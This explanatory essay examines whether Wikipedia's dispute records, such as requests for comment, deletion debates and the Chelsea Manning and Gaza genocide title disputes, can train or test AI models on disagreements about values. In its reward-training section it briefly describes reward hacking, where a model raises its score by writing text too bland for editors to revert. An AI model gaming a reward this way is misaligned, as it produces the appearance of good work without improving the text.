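# Using Wikipedia's Dispute Records to Train and Test AI Models on Disagreements about Values

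## Wikipedia's dispute records and the case for using them

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Its English edition has more than 6.8 million articles, and almost anyone may change almost any of them, so editors often disagree. The site's software keeps old versions of the articles and the pages where editors argued over their content. A *dispute record* is the stored material from one such disagreement, including the comments, the competing versions of the text, the rules that editors cited and the outcome.

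People ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, about abortion, immigration and wars. Many such questions involve *normative disputes*, which are disagreements about what is right, fair or worth saying that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A developer who wants a model to handle these disputes well needs examples of people working through them, along with some sign of how each one ended. Most such examples are private or were never written down, but Wikipedia's dispute records are public and include outcomes. How useful those outcomes are depends on how editors reach them.

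### The rules editors argue from

The most important rule here is the *neutral point of view*, which requires articles to describe disputes without joining them. Editors cannot set this rule aside, even by agreement. It includes the principle of *due weight*, which gives each view space and prominence in proportion to its standing in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the general public. For example, the article on the Earth leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth because so few reliable sources take it seriously, but an article about flat-Earth belief can describe it at length.

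A factually correct article can still fail to be neutral in this sense, because it can leave out a competing account that readers ought to know about or give a fact more prominence than the sources do. According to Wikipedia's NPOV (neutral point of view) dispute page, most neutrality disputes arise when an editor believes a claim is a fact and mistakenly concludes that an article stating it must be neutral.

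*Consensus* also has a special meaning on the site. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, it means the decision supported by the best arguments, which are those that rest on the site's own rules. It requires neither unanimity nor a majority. "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight, however many people write it, and a well-argued minority can in principle prevail. A small group cannot overrule what the wider community has settled.

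Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, thinks this corrupts the original idea. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger writes that consensus once meant rivals agreed on a text that set out their competing positions fairly, without having to settle on one. The complaint matters for AI training because a record marked "consensus" could be an example of getting opponents to accept a shared description of their dispute or of judging whose argument fits the rules better, which are different skills.

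### From an edit to arbitration

A dispute usually begins when one editor changes an article and another *reverts* the change, restoring the earlier text. An edit has presumed consensus until someone objects. Many disagreements end at this point because one side finds a wording the other can accept. If the two keep undoing each other's work, they are in an edit war, which the rules forbid, and administrators can block them for it.

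The next step is discussion on the *talk page*, the discussion page attached to each article. Almost every later step requires this discussion, and Wikipedia's dispute resolution page states that arguing through the one-line summaries attached to edits does not count. This helps researchers because a dispute that reaches a later stage should already have been discussed on the talk page. An editor may also add a dispute tag, a notice warning readers that the article's neutrality is in question. Tags are easy to misuse, and some editors do little to an article except add or remove one.

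If editors can't agree on the talk page, they can bring in outsiders. When exactly two editors disagree, either can ask for a third opinion, which Wikipedia's third opinion page describes as voluntary, nonbinding and informal. Specialised noticeboards take questions on subjects such as neutrality, fringe theories and the reliability of a source. On the dispute resolution noticeboard, volunteer mediators help the parties look for a compromise. Each party first summarises the dispute, preferably in under 2,000 characters. One minor dispute, in the noticeboard's Archive 206, was over how to format lists of football results, and a party summed it up as one user's preference against established policy. Researchers often treat *escalation*, the step from the talk page to outside mediation, as a sign that the discussion failed.

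An editor can seek opinions from a wider group through a *request for comment* (RfC). The editor posts a neutrally worded question on the talk page, a bot alerts people who have signed up to hear about such requests, and the discussion normally stays open for 30 days. Then, if the matter needs it, a *closer*, who should have had no part in the dispute, reads the whole discussion and writes a statement of what the participants decided. Many RfCs never get a formal close.

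Much of the informal guidance for closers is in Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions*, which is advice rather than policy. Its first principle is that a closer describes a decision and does not make one. Editors call it a "supervote" when a closer's own opinion settles the matter. Closers should give more weight to arguments firmly based in policy, discount those that misread it, and give little or no weight to people recruited by one side or to extra accounts run by the same person. The number of people on each side still matters somewhat. As a very rough guide, a result of "no consensus" goes with support between 30 and 70 per cent, and the strength of the arguments counts more as support nears either end of that range.

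When a Wikipedia discussion ends in "no consensus", something still has to happen to the article, and usually one side gets what it wanted. The outcome depends on the subject and on which version came earlier. The text commonly goes back to what it was before the proposal, and an article up for deletion normally stays. But contentious material about a living person often comes out, even if it was there first.

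The Arbitration Committee, a panel of experienced editors whose decisions bind the parties, is the last step in dispute resolution. According to Wikipedia's arbitration requests page, it mainly handles serious conduct disputes that the community has been unable to resolve. It does not rule on what articles should contain. A dispute counts as one about conduct if no real disagreement would remain once the editor in question behaved properly. An arbitration ruling is therefore decent evidence about who broke the rules of discussion, but very poor evidence about whose text was better.

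### Deletion discussions and the shape of the archive

Wikipedia has a separate process for deciding whether an article should exist. A registered user nominates the article for deletion, editors debate it on a dedicated page, and a closer announces the result after at least seven days, or sooner if the answer is obvious. Editors can keep the article, delete it, merge it into another, redirect its title, or send it back to draft. According to Wikipedia's Articles for deletion page, editors often nominate more than a hundred articles in a day.

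Deletion discussions are the easiest dispute records to turn into data. The question hardly varies, and participants put their recommendation in bold, so a simple program can pick out "keep" or "delete". However, the editor who closes the discussion weighs the arguments rather than counting the recommendations. In one debate in Wikipedia's Articles for deletion log for 27 June 2023, the closer discounted a fairly large number of "keep" recommendations that had no basis in policy, but still kept the article because later comments cited new sources and hardly anyone had rebutted them. A tally of the bold words would miss this reasoning. Deleting an article also removes its history from public view, so the public can read the argument but not the text it was about.

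| Stage | What stays in the archive |
|---|---|
| Edit and revert | The competing versions, with dates, account names and edit summaries |
| Talk page | Signed and dated comments, proposed wordings, links to rules and sources |
| Dispute tag | The dates on which editors added and removed it |
| Third opinion or noticeboard | The question, the outsiders' views and the parties' replies |
| Mediation | Each party's summary, the volunteer's suggestions and a note on how the case ended |
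| Request for comment | The question and the participants' positions with their reasons |
| Closure | A statement of the outcome, often with an explanation |
| Arbitration | Evidence, findings about conduct, and any sanctions |
| Deletion discussion | The nomination, the bolded recommendations and the result; the article's own history only if it survives |

### An invented example

Suppose fourteen editors are having a familiar kind of argument about the first sentence of an article on a political party. The sentence has long called the party "a political party", and one editor wants to change this to "a far-right political party". The label would then be in *Wikipedia's own voice*, meaning that the article would state it as fact without attributing it to anyone.

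Nine editors say yes. They argue that most newspapers and political scientists who write about the party use the term, and that softening it would give the party's description of itself more weight than it deserves. The five who say no accept that the sources use the term, but regard it as a damaging judgement that readers should be able to trace to the people who made it. Editors on both sides say they could accept a sentence that attributes the label to named sources.

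After 30 days a closer reads the discussion. Nine out of fourteen is 64 per cent, within the rough range for "no consensus", and both sides have a respectable argument from the neutrality rule. So the closer finds no consensus for using "far-right" in Wikipedia's own voice, but finds agreement on attributing the label to named sources. The essay on closing encourages closers to identify such agreement between people who are split on another point. It also warns them against imposing a compromise that nobody proposed, but here the participants had raised attribution themselves.

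Fourteen participants is a good turnout for a Wikipedia discussion, by one editor's account. The editor wrote on the Discussions for discussion page in December 2023 that experienced colleagues regard fourteen as too few to settle anything, though few discussions draw even half that many. This was an impression, and the editor wished for proper statistics.

### How language models learn, and how researchers test them

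In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of documents. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability *p* of the token that really came next, which in mathematical terms means lowering the average of −log *p*. Nobody tells the model which documents are wise or fair. From the far-right debate it would learn how Wikipedia editors talk and what kinds of reply tend to follow what kinds of comment. Wikipedia's articles have been used regularly in pretraining for years. They supplied most of the training text for BERT, an influential model from 2018, as Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) recount in *Wikimedia data for AI*, a review of the datasets that researchers have made from Wikipedia and its sister projects.

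*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of inputs paired with the outputs a developer wants. The input might be the proposed sentence and all fourteen comments, and the output the result of the debate. A dataset builder could record that result as an *outcome label* of "no consensus", as the closer's full finding about attribution, or as a *soft label* of 64 per cent in favour, which preserves the split. Each would teach the model something quite different from the same debate. Johnson and colleagues could point to existing work that included one of Kaffee's own projects, in which a model learned to predict, from editors' comments in deletion discussions, whether they wanted the article deleted and which policy they would cite.

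*Training on rewards* doesn't require an example answer to copy. The model writes several outputs, each output is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual set-up, if the reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. For the far-right sentence, a developer might reward wordings that the fourteen editors would probably accept. However, training can raise the score without improving the wording. If the reward were simply that nobody reverts the text, a model could earn it by writing sentences too bland for anyone to bother reverting.

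A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Johnson and colleagues adopt four requirements for a good one: it represents the task it is meant to measure, its data are accurate and unambiguous, it ranks models correctly, and it discourages biased or harmful models. The second requirement is hard to meet with dispute records, almost by definition. Leakage is another problem. Wikipedia is in the pretraining data of many models, so a model that gives the closer's answer to an old dispute may be reproducing it from its training data. One remedy is to use only material that editors wrote after the model's training data ends.

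### The argument in six premises

Johnson and Redi work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and Kaffee was at the AI company Hugging Face when the three published their review in November 2024. They urged AI researchers to pay more attention to talk pages and other places where editors collaborate. They found that anyone could download the raw pages, but that no standard, cleaned-up dataset of them existed, only one-off efforts such as WikiConv, a collection of talk-page conversations. The standard dataset of article text, by contrast, had over 100,000 downloads in August 2024 alone.

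They found a similar gap in testing. Researchers had built benchmarks for spotting and removing biased language, but none for judging whether an existing article gives each view its due weight. For writing new text, the closest benchmark was WikiContradict, which tests how models handle contradictory sources.

Their main aim was to get models that are more useful to Wikipedia's editors, though they expected such models to be more useful elsewhere too, since neutrality fits well with developers' efforts to reduce bias. They also set a limit: they thought it undesirable to leave judgements about the reliability of sources to AI. Using the archive to teach or test how models handle disagreements about values in general is a more ambitious project, and it needs a longer argument:

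1. The records hold disputes about values.
2. Their outcomes measure something worth learning.
3. Training can extract it.
4. Tests built on the records measure the right skill.
5. The skill transfers beyond an encyclopedia.
6. The people in the records are an acceptable sample.

Different uses depend on different premises. Someone who only wants a test doesn't need the third, and someone who only wants to train a model doesn't need the fourth, at least until they check whether the training worked. A tool that helps editors summarise their own discussions barely depends on the fifth.

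None of the six is obviously true, even of the invented case. The fourteen editors may really be arguing about which newspapers are reliable, in which case the dispute has little to do with values and better information might end it. The outcome may have depended on who happened to take part that month. A model trained on thousands of similar debates might learn that comments full of links to policy tend to win, but not why, and a test might reward it for that.

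The fifth premise is a strong assumption. Attributing a label to named sources works well in an encyclopedia because a sentence can report two views at once. Attribution would not settle a disagreement between two parents about whether to send their child to a religious school, because they still have to choose one school. As for the sixth, the fourteen editors are volunteers who chose to work on the opening line of an article about a political party. Members of the party, its voters and the people it campaigns against may all be missing from the discussion.

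## Value disputes in an encyclopedia that forbids taking sides

The first premise was that dispute records contain disputes about values. This is harder to check than it looks, because an article's topic doesn't reliably show what its editors are arguing about. Editors of the article on abortion may be arguing about the date of a court ruling, and a dispute that is largely about values can start over one word before a health ministry's name.

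### Four kinds of disagreement

Wikipedia editors can disagree about facts, meaning what happened or what a source contains, and about what one of the site's rules means or whether it applies. They can also disagree about procedure, such as whether someone should have asked before making a change. A normative dispute is a disagreement about values.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the editors would still argue if they agreed on every fact and on what every source contains. If they would stop, the dispute was factual. If they would continue, it may be a normative dispute, but they may also be reading a rule differently or resent how someone pushed a change through. If they also agreed on what the rules mean and everyone had followed the proper steps, any remaining disagreement would be about values.

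Editors can still disagree after they stop arguing over an article's text. On Wikipedia, agreement about the sources often settles what an article will contain, and an editor who has lost the argument about sources may stop posting on the talk page while still thinking the result is wrong.

The test's obvious weakness is that nobody can rerun an old dispute with the facts agreed. The best evidence is probably how editors respond when someone answers their objections. If an editor complains about weak sources and then accepts the change once someone finds better ones, the complaint was probably sincere. An editor who raises a new objection each time probably cares about something else, though a merely stubborn editor would do much the same.

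### The naming of Chelsea Manning

Most real disputes mix disagreements about values with disagreements about procedure and rules. On 22 August 2013 Manning, the US Army private who had leaked documents to WikiLeaks, announced that she was a woman and wanted to be called Chelsea. An editor renamed the Wikipedia article from "Bradley Manning" to "Chelsea Manning" the same day. Editors began arguing almost at once, and the early discussion in Wikipedia's *Talk:Chelsea Manning/Archive 5* (2013) opens with a complaint that the change was controversial and so needed a formal discussion first. Editors also disagreed about whether to apply a guideline on how to write about a person's identity or a separate rule that an article's title should be the name that sources most commonly use.

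| Kind of disagreement | The question in the Manning dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which name do reliable sources use now? | A survey of the sources |
| Meaning of a rule | Does the identity guideline cover titles, or does the common-name rule decide? | Clearer wording in the rules |
| Procedure | Could an editor rename the article without a formal discussion? | Holding the discussion |
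| Values | Should a person's own wish decide what others call them? | Moral argument, if anything |

By early September a panel of three administrators had restored the old title, finding "a clear absence of consensus for the page to be moved" (Hern, 2013, *Chelsea Manning gets put back in the closet by Wikipedia*). Although readers again saw the title "Bradley Manning", the administrators stressed that they were undoing a move and had not chosen that name, which would have required a consensus of its own.

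Editors agreed on the title "Chelsea Manning" in October. According to the FAQ on Wikipedia's *Talk:Chelsea Manning*, most sources now use "Chelsea", which makes it the common name. Editors also rejected "Private Manning", which would have avoided choosing between first names.

NPR, the American public radio network, faced the same question and answered it on moral grounds. Its managing editor for standards wrote in a memo that the network ought to honour Manning's wish because "we allow people to decide what they want to be called", as quoted in iMediaEthics' *Which Media Outlets will call Bradley Manning, Chelsea?* Wikipedia chose the same name after newsrooms like NPR's had already made much of the moral decision. Many Wikipedia editors no doubt had strong views about respect, but the official reason for the title is that such organisations were using the name.

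The recorded outcome reversed between August and October, although the question of whether people should get to choose their own names had not changed. A model that treated both outcomes as answers to that question would be learning from contradictory data.

### How values become arguments about rules

Editors have good reason to argue this way, since closers discount arguments without a basis in the rules. An editor with a moral conviction therefore has to look for a rule that supports the same conclusion. "It's insulting to use her old name" becomes "most sources use the new one". "Don't give these people a platform" becomes a complaint that the article gives their views undue weight. An editor who thinks a man doesn't deserve an article will argue that he isn't *notable*, which on Wikipedia means, roughly, that independent sources haven't covered him in any depth.

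Article titles show this particularly well. Wikipedia's policy on them says a good title should be recognisable, natural, precise, concise and consistent with the titles of similar articles. None of these is a moral quality. A separate rule covers judgemental titles, but even there the accepted argument against a title is that it isn't neutral, and an editor who simply calls it cruel is unlikely to get it changed.

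In July 2024, Wikipedia editors opened a request for comment on whether articles citing the Gaza Health Ministry's figures for deaths in the Gaza war should call the ministry "Hamas-run". They decided by about three to one to omit the qualifier in nearly all cases, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Place a Near Total Ban on Calling Gaza Health Ministry “Hamas-Run”* (2024).

The two sides could have agreed that Hamas governed Gaza and ran the ministry. Someone might still want to label the ministry as Hamas-run because readers deserve to know that one party to a war is supplying the numbers. Someone else might object that repeating the label invites readers to dismiss the dead. Some of this disagreement is factual, since people might change their minds if they learned that the figures were accurate or badly inflated. But some of it is about what a writer owes to readers and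 to the people counted in the statistics. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors are instead supposed to consider how reliable sources usually refer to the ministry.

This kind of translation is valuable because people who will never agree about a war can at least look at the same newspapers. Reagle (2005) suggested in *Is the Wikipedia Neutral?* that the neutrality policy, which people wrongly see as a source of conflict, may act as a "heat shield" that reduces conflict and turns what remains towards writing an encyclopedia.

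### A title with the word "genocide"

The third dispute was over the title of the article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In May 2024 editors opened a *requested move*, a formal discussion about renaming an article, with three options: "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". The discussion ran for about two months, and Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) quotes the closing statement at length.

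Supporters of "Gaza genocide" argued that it was the most common term in reliable sources, and many added that scholars had reached a consensus. Supporters also pointed to articles such as "Extraterrestrial life", whose titles don't imply that their subjects exist. Opponents replied that many sources disputed the charge, so an unqualified title would break the rule against non-neutral titles. They thought either of the other options would better describe an article about a debate.

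Much of this dispute is factual or legal. Genocide in international law requires intent to destroy a group, and better evidence about intent would change some people's minds. But editors also cited a poll in which a third of Middle East scholars saw Israel's actions as genocide and another 41 per cent as major war crimes "akin to genocide". Two editors could accept those numbers and still disagree about whether they justify the article's title. One may think it worse to wrongly accuse a state of so grave a crime, and the other to use a softer word for an atrocity while it is going on, a disagreement that a survey of sources can't settle.

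The closer counted roughly 23 editors for "question", 26 for "accusation" and 32 for "Gaza genocide", with some supporting more than one option. When asked later, the closer put the split at around 31 to 27 for "Gaza genocide" over the other two. That is 53 per cent, well inside the rough range given for "no consensus" in the essay on closing. However, the closer gave less weight to a fair number of comments for the losing options because they amounted to "there is no Gaza genocide" and did not refer to policy. Supporters of "Gaza genocide" had brought detailed analyses of sources, which opponents contested but, in the closer's view, did not convincingly rebut. The closer declared a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide", but found no consensus on which title the rule against non-neutral titles favoured.

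So the comments that stated their writers' views most directly counted for less. This is how the system is meant to work, and it would apply equally to someone who wrote only "of course it's genocide". But a model trained to predict outcomes from this record would learn to give more weight to comments that turn a conviction into a claim about sources or rules, because those comments carry the most weight in the disputes.

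If sources decide the outcome, people who care about it will fight over the sources. An editor who has moderated Israeli-Palestinian topics told the Jewish Journal that when people complain of bias on Wikipedia, they almost always mean bias in the academic sources. A former editor, who opposed the title, thought that the side with more people looking for sources would find more to support it.

### A shared rulebook

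The three disputes support a weaker form of the first premise. People bring conflicting values to Wikipedia, and the conflict affects what they write, but it usually appears in the archive indirectly, in arguments about common names and due weight.

Those arguments also depend on rules that all participants are supposed to accept. In the essay *We need to innovate with Wikimedia decision-making*, Lodewijk (2026), a long-standing editor who researches deliberative democracy, reports that research has found the community's policy discussions "remarkably argument-driven and grounded in shared principles". Lodewijk also complains that many of the policies date from the early 2000s and have hardly changed, because the community struggles to agree on rewrites. This frustrates reformers but helps anyone building a dataset, since editors in 2024 were appealing to many of the same principles as editors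 in 2008.

Most people who disagree about values have no procedure like Wikipedia's. Suppose a brother and sister are arguing about whether to use a relative's new name. They have no newspapers to count, no rule about common usage, and no one to decide the outcome after 30 days. They need to talk about respect, habit and perhaps religion. NPR's memo made that kind of argument in a few sentences, but Wikipedia's editors had reason to avoid it. A model that had learned its approach from the Manning record might skip these subjects and tell them which name most people use.

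A developer could try to recover editors' values by having people annotate old discussions with what each editor seemed to care about. That might work, but the annotators would be guessing at motives, because two editors may make the same argument about sources for opposite reasons, or for no moral reason at all.

### Sanger's case against enforced consensus

Wikipedia co-founder Sanger thinks the system fails by its own standards. Under Wikipedia's rules, consensus cannot override neutrality, yet an article can state as fact the position that a closer judges better argued. Sanger argues that if someone has to enforce a controversial position against people who keep objecting, there was no real consensus and the text is not neutral.

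Sanger's proposed remedy is to separate substantive questions from editorial ones. "Did Israel commit genocide?" is substantive, while "How should the article describe the different views on whether Israel committed genocide?" is editorial. Sanger thinks people may never agree on the first but have a decent chance of agreeing on the second, and wants the consensus process to settle only editorial questions. Elsewhere, Sanger says that readers should be unable to tell which side an article's writers are on.

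The need for enforcement is weak support for this argument, since one persistent editor who believes the Earth is flat can make enforcement necessary. The stronger point is that a closer who picks the better argument may not have described the disagreement fairly. Wikipedia's other founder, Jimmy Wales, came to a similar view of the Gaza article without asking for new rules. When the requested move ended in 2024, the article's first sentence attributed the accusation to the people making it. By November 2025 the article described the destruction of the Palestinian people without attribution, and Wales wrote on the talk page that the claim was "highly contested", as reported in Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). He wanted the opening to say, roughly, that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either made or rejected the charge, according to Ynet's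 *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*.

One answer to Sanger is that neutrality was always supposed to describe how editors work rather than the finished text. Reagle gave a version of this answer two decades earlier, writing that neutrality in Wikipedia's culture is less an end result than a process in which editors try to explain one another's views as sympathetically as they can. Reagle's later book, *Good Faith Collaboration*, treats neutrality towards claims and good faith towards people as complementary attitudes. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) suspect that other researchers neglect the subject partly because they misunderstand how Wikipedia defines neutrality. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's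 Neutrality* (2025), a draft of their guidance warned that a neutral point of view does not necessarily mean neutral content.

This explains how an article can be unbalanced without anyone breaking a rule, but it only partly answers Sanger. Reagle defines a neutral claim as one that satisfies the groups concerned, or at least leaves them with "mutually unsatisfactory" terms. An article that one side welcomes and the other regards as slander does not obviously meet that definition. Reagle also grants that following the rules is only as fair as the rules themselves, which are what Sanger objects to.

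The other main answer is that due weight does not mean equal weight. Wikipedia's *NeutralPointOfView*, a policy page from 2001, aimed for text that supporters and opponents could both accept, but it conceded that some ideologues never would and settled for text acceptable to "essentially rational people", which leaves someone to decide who those people are. Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), which criticizes the current policy, acknowledges that extreme minority views could get less attention from the beginning, but objects to how far editors later took the idea. According to California Insider's *He Cofounded Wikipedia, Now He Says the Site Needs a Radical Change*, Sanger objects to the ban on "false balance", which in practice requires editors to take a side when they believe the other is clearly wrong.

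Nobody can answer Sanger's editorial question without some view on the substantive one. To describe the debate about genocide fairly, an editor has to know who counts as an expert and whether half of the experts reject the charge or only a handful do. The requested move seemed to be an editorial question, since it concerned only the article's title. But according to the closer, supporters of "Gaza genocide" thought the title merely mentioned a phrase, while opponents thought it made an accusation, so the two sides disagreed about which of Sanger's questions they were answering.

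Due weight is a better defence in factual disputes than in normative ones. Sanger's second example is the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, which Wikipedia treats as a minority view without evidence, although the FBI and the US Department of Energy have disagreed. Editors may have weighed the sources badly, but the question has a true answer, and the balance of expert opinion is some evidence of what it is. In a normative dispute, the balance of published opinion shows which values are common among people who get published. That may be a sensible basis for an encyclopedia article, but it is much weaker evidence about who is right, so Sanger's objection to picking winners is strongest in these disputes.

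Other critics of Sanger think the rules are fine but too few people are willing to do the work. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* argues that the rules already allow balanced articles on controversial subjects if editors put in a huge amount of research, patience and cooperation. Edit History's *Larry Sanger’s Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked* makes much the same point about an earlier set of Sanger's proposals. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that the community banned Sanger in June 2026 for canvassing, which means improperly recruiting people to a discussion. The ban was for his conduct and has no bearing on whether his argument is right.

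### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a more hopeful view of people who agree on a text but little else. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, he argued that people who disagree about basic principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, partly by setting those principles aside. If one person wants to protect a rare plant because humans have duties to nature, and another because it might yield a medicine, they can support the same law without either having to persuade the other. Sunstein thought that judges do this all the time, and that it lets people show respect for one another's deepest commitments.

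The eventual agreement on "Chelsea Manning" could be of this kind. An editor who believed that people have a right to choose their names could support the title, and so could an editor who cared only about what newspapers print. Sunstein's two conservationists can each give their real reason, but on Wikipedia both editors have a stronger case if they cite the newspapers. The record may therefore show them agreeing on their reasons when they agreed only on the title.

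The Gaza decision fits Sunstein's idea badly, because many people on the losing side never accepted the result. Someone formally challenged it on 22 July 2024. A dataset built from requested moves would still label the outcome of both this discussion and the Manning discussion of October 2013 as "moved".

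## What the recorded outcomes measure

A dataset that labels both decisions "moved" does not show how differently they ended. Editors may have supported the Manning title for different reasons, but many opposed the Gaza title and never accepted it. The second premise in the case for using dispute records was that their outcomes measure something worth learning, which depends on what produced those outcomes.

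### Five explanations for one result

Suppose ten editors debate whether to delete an article about a footbridge. Seven want to delete it because the bridge is obscure. Then one of the other three finds two long newspaper histories of the bridge, and in the end the article stays. A dataset builder would record this as "keep", but the article could have stayed for at least five different reasons.

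The closer may have decided that the newspaper histories showed the bridge was notable and that nobody had answered them, in which case the outcome reflects the *better argument*. Or several of the seven may have changed their minds, leaving a *majority* in favor of keeping the article. Perhaps the seven still disliked the article but thought the result was fair, which would be *acceptance by the losers*. The closer may also have found no consensus, in which case the article stays because of a *default rule*. Or the debate may have continued until only the bridge's admirers were still replying, and the outcome reflects *exhaustion*.

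Several of these can be true at once, since a good argument often wins a majority, but a model would learn something different from each. Outcomes that reflect the better argument could teach it to judge arguments, while outcomes that reflect the majority would teach it to guess what Wikipedia editors like. Acceptance by the losers is the closest of the five to what a mediator wants. A default mostly depends on which version of the text came first, and exhaustion favors the editors with the most free time.

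Wikipedia's policy favours the better argument, and the essay on closing allows some weight for the number of editors on each side. Researchers have some evidence on what closers and editors do in practice.

### A third of requests for comment go stale

Jane Im, then a graduate student at the University of Michigan, led a study of how requests for comment end, with Amy Zhang and David Karger of MIT and Christopher Schilling of the Wikimedia Foundation. Im (2018) published the data, which cover 7,316 requests on English Wikipedia, as *rfc.sql*. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, Zhang's doctoral thesis (2019), gives the fullest account of the work.

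The requests date from 2011 to 2017. The researchers found them through Legobot, a bot that advertises each new request and later takes its tag off. They could work out what happened to 7,087 of them:

- A closer wrote a formal statement for 4,086, or about 57.7 per cent.
- Another 672, or 9.5 per cent, ended informally when an editor removed the tag, for example because the answer was obvious or the person who asked had withdrawn the question.
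- The remaining 2,329, or 32.9 per cent, went stale, meaning that the discussion stopped, nobody closed it and the bot removed the tag.

The last two groups are approximate. If the participants agreed on an answer but forgot about the tag, the researchers would have counted the request as stale.

The average request for comment drew 34 comments from about 12 people, though a few very large ones raise these averages (one had 831 participants). The invented debate about the far-right label, with its fourteen editors, would therefore be fairly ordinary.

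To find out why so many requests never get a formal close, the researchers interviewed ten of Wikipedia's most frequent closers and read a random sample of 40 unclosed requests. In 22 of the 40, participants had commented on the request itself. In 14 of those, the problem was something the person who started the request had done, for example asking a vague or slanted question. Four had explicit complaints about bickering. In another four, everyone seemed to agree, so a closing statement would have added little.

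The closers also gave reasons for avoiding some discussions that a reader could not have found in the discussions themselves. Some topics bored them or needed expertise they lacked. Six of the ten mentioned discussions too complicated to make sense of, and three said they tended to leave the most contentious ones to someone else. One closer thought that a very long or heated policy discussion "needs one of Wikipedia's big names to close". Another had closed a fight between two large factions, and opponents later held this against the closer when they applied for a role on the site. Two avoided requests involving editors they were on bad terms with.

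This makes the closed requests a skewed sample. Some of the missing requests were too easy to need a closer, but others were so long or bitter that nobody wanted to close them. Arguments about values probably fall into the second group more often than arguments about dates, so a dataset of formal closures may contain too few of the disputes that a developer interested in values would want. Including the stale requests as "no change" would not solve this, because nobody decided against a change.

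The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale, using 61 features of the participants, the discussion and the page. Given the whole discussion, it was right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for always guessing "not stale". After one week, its accuracy was above 70 per cent. (MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, a news article about the study, slightly overstates this by giving the 75 per cent figure for the first week.) The most useful features included the number of comments and the age of the participants' accounts. Longer discussions were slightly more likely to go stale, and discussions with experienced editors were more likely to get a result. None of the features measured the quality of the arguments, which makes sense for predicting whether a volunteer will take on a tedious job. But it also means that whether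 a dispute has an outcome at all depends partly on who took part.

### What closers say they weigh

Six of the ten closers told the researchers that a request for comment is not a vote and that factors such as the strength of the arguments and how well they fit policy should count. Two said that the majority still matters. One of them said of the idea that editors are voting, "It kind of is in a sense." The rules ask closers to judge arguments, which gives them a reason to say that they do, so the admissions that the majority matters deserve slightly more trust than the denials that editors are voting.

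The poll numbers can't show whether closers weigh arguments or count votes. About half of the requests had a section for a poll, and most yes-or-no polls leaned strongly one way. When ten editors support a proposal and one opposes it, both methods will nearly always give the same answer.

It also matters whether two closers would reach the same result. One interviewee closed a request jointly with a colleague and discovered that their own first conclusion was wrong. Another described a joint closure in which everyone read the discussion separately and agreed on all but a couple of minor points. These are anecdotes, but researchers could measure how much an outcome label depends on who wrote it by having several closers independently judge the same hundred discussions. One account had closed 352 requests, equal to almost 9 per cent of the formal closures in the data, so one person's habits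 could noticeably affect a dataset.

There is less evidence on whether the losers accept these results. A list that two editors maintain has 80 requests whose closures were reviewed, about 1 per cent of the total. Reviewers upheld 40 per cent of these closures and changed 25 per cent. Editors who disagree with a result may instead complain on the closer's talk page, start a new request a year later, or give up, so the small number of reviews is only weak evidence that losers are usually content.

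### Dispute tags and escalation

Other researchers have taken their labels from what editors do during a dispute. An early example, *A Piece of My Mind* (Wang and Cardie, 2014), uses 3,609 talk-page discussions that editors had tagged as disputes and the same number from pages that had never had such a tag. Its best classifier told the two apart with 80 per cent accuracy. Part of this was easy, because the disputes averaged 45 turns and the other discussions 23. Features such as length and the number of participants were enough to reach almost 72 per cent.

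Nearly all of the disputes (3,484) were requests for comment, so the label mostly shows that someone wanted outside opinions. The label can help a researcher find arguments in a huge archive, but it doesn't show who prevailed, even in the 105 discussions that editors had marked as resolved.

The WikiDisputes dataset uses escalation to mediation as its outcome. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, matched dispute tags on articles to the nearest relevant talk-page conversation and found 7,425 disputes that had not gone to mediation. For disputes that had, they searched the archives of the dispute resolution noticeboard, which held 2,520 cases. They excluded 2,134 that had ended in a "general closure", often because the parties had not discussed the matter enough beforehand. Volunteers had closed 237 of the other 386 as successes and 149 as failures. Matching these cases to conversations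 and filtering them left 201 escalated disputes.

The researchers treat escalation as a sign that the talk-page discussion was unconstructive. This is reasonable as a claim about the talk page, but escalation is a poor guide to how the dispute ended, because 61 per cent of those 386 mediations succeeded. A dispute that never escalated may still have ended badly because, as they acknowledge, its participants may not have known about mediation or may not have thought it worth the trouble. The researchers also read 35 conversations to judge for themselves whether each was constructive, and agreed with the label in 25.

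The best model scored 0.40 on a measure that averages the share of its escalation warnings that are correct as it catches more of the real cases. A standard measure of toxic language scored 0.14, barely above the 0.12 from random guessing, so rudeness alone was almost useless for predicting escalation. Disputes were more likely to escalate when participants often used "you" and less likely when they used hedging phrases.

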